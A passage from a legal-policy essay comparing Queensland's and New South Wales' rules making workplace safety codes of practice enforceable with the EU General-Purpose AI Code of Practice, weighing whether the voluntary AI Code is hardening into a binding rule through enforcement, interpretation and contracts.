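Section 26A also omits the words "so far as is reasonably practicable", which appear in the Act's neighbouring duties. Suppose a code calls for barriers wherever trucks and pedestrians share a floor, and a small warehouse moves one truck for ten minutes a week. In Britain, the owner could argue that permanent barriers were grossly disproportionate to the risk. In Queensland, a better argument would be that closing the floor for those ten minutes protects people just as well, which should be easy to show.

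The Queensland employer may be better off on the burden of proof. Lyons explains that the 1995 Act made the defendant prove that it had taken all reasonably practicable steps, whereas the 2011 Act left the prosecution to prove every element of an offence. He saw a "not-insignificant case" for restoring the reverse burden but left the question to a national review. Section 26A does not specify who must prove that an alternative was good enough. Its wording presents the alternative as one of two ways to comply, though a prosecutor might argue that it is an exception the defendant must prove.

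#### New South Wales follows

New South Wales passed its own version of Queensland's law on 27 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Mallesons' *NSW Approved Safety Codes of Practice are now mandatory*. The wording in NSW Parliament's *Industrial Relations and Other Legislation Amendment (Workplace Protections) Bill 2025* is almost identical to Queensland's. Baker McKenzie says the change is meant to raise the standard of safety management in the state's workplaces, and noted in 2025 that codes elsewhere in Australia still served only as evidence.

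Headlines calling the codes "mandatory" or "legally binding" omit that a business can still choose a method at least as safe as the code's. Holding Redlich's *Codes of practice now mandatory in New South Wales* (2026) includes that option in its text, but a busy manager may remember only the title. The British misunderstanding of 1994 could easily recur in a stronger form.

SafeWork NSW, the state regulator, now describes codes as "minimum performance standards". It says that "must" usually refers to an existing legal duty, "may" marks an option, and "should" now identifies the standard that a business has to meet or match. A "should" written years ago as advice has therefore acquired legal force without any change to the text.

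Mallesons gives the example of a code on psychosocial hazards, such as excessive workloads and bullying. Many organisations saw it as best practice when the regulator issued it in May 2021, but since July 2026 it has contained enforceable minimum standards. Where a code recommends an Australian technical standard, the regulator also considers it reasonable to treat that standard as part of the code, so the code's effect can extend to documents that Parliament and the minister never examined closely.

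The practical change may still be modest, because the regulator already relied on the codes to show that businesses had not done what was reasonably practicable. Mallesons answers "yes and no" to the question of whether section 26A changes anything. It expects that the regulator may bring more prosecutions based purely on failure to follow a code, and recommends that every business do a gap analysis comparing its practices with the codes. The European Commission suggests the same exercise to AI providers that reject the Code.

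New South Wales also made enforcement less dependent on the regulator's resources. Under the bill, a union with a member concerned in the matter could prosecute if it had consulted the regulator and the regulator had declined to act. The court could direct part of the fine to the union. No customer, rival or trade union can prosecute an AI provider under Article 55, because only the Commission can enforce it.

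### Evidence that the EU Code is hardening

The Commission already uses the Code as a yardstick for everyone, since it suggests that even non-signatories compare their own measures with it.

The European Commission took this further on 28 October 2026, when it published its report on Commitment 8, which deals with responsibility for systemic risk. The report asks how to interpret the commitment's three measures and answers with the methods that lawyers use for legislation:

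- **Literal interpretation** starts from the ordinary meaning of the words.
- **Systematic interpretation** considers the surrounding text and related law.
- **Teleological interpretation** considers the purpose of the provision.

It also applies two general principles of EU law. Proportionality limits a requirement to what its purpose justifies, and *effet utile* favours a reading that gives a provision practical effect.

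These methods can turn a vague undertaking into a demanding one. Measure 8.2 requires "appropriate" resources for the people responsible for risk, including staff, money, information and computing power. Suppose a large provider assigns one part-time employee to check its whole risk system. The word "appropriate" does not by itself rule this out, but if one person could never check the system properly, the resources would be inadequate under a reading based on purpose and practical effect.

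The report also says that "providers are required" to carry out the measures, although only signatories have undertaken to do so. This may be loose drafting in an abstract, but people tend to write that way about rules. On the other hand, officials need some method of interpreting any text they apply, and a company can prepare better for published reasoning than for an official's private view. The report shows that the Code is becoming a firmer standard for assessing providers, although it gives the Code no new legal status.

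Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), published twelve days after the Code, suggested that the Code could become the groundwork for a "quasi-regulatory framework". The firm noticed that the final version had replaced softer phrases such as "reasonable endeavours" with more directive wording. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) acknowledged that the Code was not binding but called it the "default and straightforward means" of demonstrating compliance, and most people stick with a default even when they have other options.

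Mistakes about the law have a similar effect. A board that wrongly believed the Code gave its followers a presumption of conformity would think refusing it meant giving up a legal advantage. For decades, British employers made a similar mistake about guidance.

Customers may do more than officials to make the Code binding in practice. Mishcon de Reya expects it to influence what firms that build on other companies' models can demand in their contracts. For example, signatories have to give those firms technical documentation within 14 days of a request. If a bank wrote that deadline into its contract with a model provider, missing it would be a breach of contract, regardless of the Commission's view. The bank could demand the same term from a provider that had refused to sign the Code. Such terms would be strong evidence of adoption by others, but so far they are only a prediction, and most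 of these contracts are confidential.

### Evidence that companies still have a choice

The law, however, suggests that the Code has not become binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) concludes that the Code "cannot discharge a duty". In July 2026, the EU also removed the Commission's power to give the Code general validity, which it is unlikely to have done if it wanted the Code to become binding.

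Meta has also refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only one chapter, but both still offer their models. This does not prove that companies can comply in other ways, since a company can decline to sign and then quietly copy every measure. The AI Office's response to Meta's own methods would be more useful evidence. The Code is still optional for Meta if the Office accepts a different method that works as well, but it has become a rule in practice if the Office responds with a list of the Code's measures that Meta has missed.

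The Code's broad wording also slows its hardening into a rule, because two providers can follow the same measure in quite different ways. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* found that the drafters had cut detail on what a risk framework should contain and relied more on general principles. This fits with Mishcon de Reya's observation about directive wording, because the final text is firmer that signatories must act but less exact about what they must do.

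Vague measures cannot make every company use the same method, at least until someone supplies the detail. Paul, Weiss thought the Commission might be hoping for the market to reach a consensus. The Commission's report on Commitment 8 offers another route, in which officials publish checklists and companies gradually adopt them. If that happened for every commitment, the checklists could become firmer rules in practice than the Code itself.

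#### Too few officials to enforce every measure

The AI Office has too few staff to police the Code in detail. Stan counted 36 people in the Office's evaluation unit, roughly one for each company that received a first information request, and a single Model Report can cover dozens of evaluations and safeguards.

Regulators with fewer officials impose fewer penalties, and a rule that nobody enforces tends to become less binding in practice. Lyons found that many inspectors in Queensland had become reluctant to issue notices after the regulator introduced new ways of auditing their work, which led to a "very large and inappropriate" fall in enforcement. He recommended more inspectors and more visible enforcement alongside the new duty to follow codes, because changing a code's legal status would achieve little if inspectors rarely used it.

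But a shortage of staff can also strengthen the Code as a yardstick, because comparing ten companies with the same text takes an official much less time than studying ten separate methods. An overworked official has good reason to ask a non-signatory why it has not done what everyone else does. Over the next few years, officials will probably compare companies closely with the Code when they are among the largest developers or after a serious incident, and give most others little attention.

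No court has yet ruled on the Code, and the Commission has not published a decision fining a provider under Article 55. The reasoning in the first such decision will help show whether the Code has become a rule in practice. The Code will remain a benchmark if the Commission proves that a provider's tests were inadequate and cites the Code as one piece of evidence. If the Commission instead treats the failure to adopt a measure in the Code as enough to prove a breach, it will have gone beyond what the AI Act allows, and the provider should challenge the decision.

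Laws outside the EU could eventually provide stronger evidence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that the EU, South Korea, Kenya and Japan had all legislated on systemic-risk assessment in some depth and placed the duty mainly on providers. This similarity does not show that anyone copied the Code. A foreign law would be much more convincing evidence of copying if it required providers to assess the Code's four named risks or accepted a Model Report as proof of compliance.

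### The case for letting a code harden

Supporters of making codes binding can argue that companies need to know what the law expects, and that a broad duty is too general to show them. Lyons relied mainly on this argument in Queensland, where unions, builders and inspectors disagreed about the status of the codes. Making the codes the minimum standard settled their status for everyone and let inspectors act on an obvious departure without first building a case that the general duty had been breached.

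The argument from equal treatment is even stronger for AI. Suppose one provider delays a release for two months so that outside experts can test its model, while a competitor uses its own staff and releases on time. If the AI Office accepts both approaches without examining them closely, the first provider loses customers because of its caution. A common minimum removes the competitor's advantage. It also helps small providers, which can follow a published text but cannot afford to design and defend their own method.

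A duty to follow a code does not have to end innovation. Queensland and New South Wales both let businesses use any other method that is at least as safe as the code's. Supporters of such a duty can also argue that codes become binding in practice anyway, and that openly changing the law is fairer than having officials apply a rule they deny exists. Businesses in New South Wales already faced arguments based on the codes in court, but since July 2026 the Act has at least set out what they must do.

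### The case against

No legislature voted on the text of the EU Code. Experts appointed by the AI Office drafted it, and they chose how capable an attacker a provider must prepare for and which four risks every signatory must assess. Signatories have accepted those choices, but Meta refused them. If officials applied them to Meta as rules, they would be binding the company to the decisions of unelected experts.

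If the Code became compulsory through habit, that would also bypass the procedure the legislature set for adopting binding common rules. The Commission would get much the same result without finding the Code inadequate or putting the rules to a vote of the member states.

The Code would also be difficult to challenge in court. The EU courts can annul only acts that are meant to have legal effects. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), the Court of Justice refused for this reason to review a Commission recommendation on online gambling that Belgium had challenged. A provider that considered the Code binding in practice would probably have to wait for a fine or an order and challenge that instead.

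The Australian approach answers part of this objection. The parliaments of Queensland and New South Wales voted to give codes legal force, so the change was open and voters can hold someone responsible for it. But the parliaments voted only on the principle, and a minister approves the text of each code, so a member of parliament who supported section 26A may never have read the code on psychosocial hazards.

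Critics can also argue that a code that has become a rule in practice preserves methods that ought to change. SafeWork NSW's list of codes includes one from February 2017 on inexperienced people working with horses, which became enforceable more than nine years later. About twenty others on the list are dated between December 2025 and July 2026, so the regulator was clearly trying to update the collection. Queensland's 1995 Act dealt with the problem by making every code expire after ten years, and Lyons recommended a compulsory review every five years.

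Either period would be far too long for AI. OpenAI's July 2026 incident, which Stan described as the first documented case of its kind, came only a year after the Code. The Code's reference to loss of control is broad enough to cover such an event, but a precise rule written in 2025 might not have covered it. The vagueness that frustrates lawyers therefore also helps the Code remain applicable as AI changes. Drafters cannot easily give companies both the certainty that supporters of hardening want and the flexibility that regulating a new technology requires.

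The right to use an equivalent method keeps a code voluntary in practice only where people can measure equivalence, which is much easier for a builder's guardrail than for an AI evaluation. A duty to match the Code's standard would therefore leave an AI provider much less freedom than the same duty leaves a builder, and many providers would follow the Code's method just to avoid arguing over whether their own was equivalent.

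For now, the case against letting voluntary provisions become rules in practice is stronger for the Code's evaluation methods than for its administrative provisions. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents, for example, are exact, easy to check and unlikely to become obsolete when the technology changes. If the EU wanted every provider to follow them, the Parliament and the Council could vote to add them to the AI Act.
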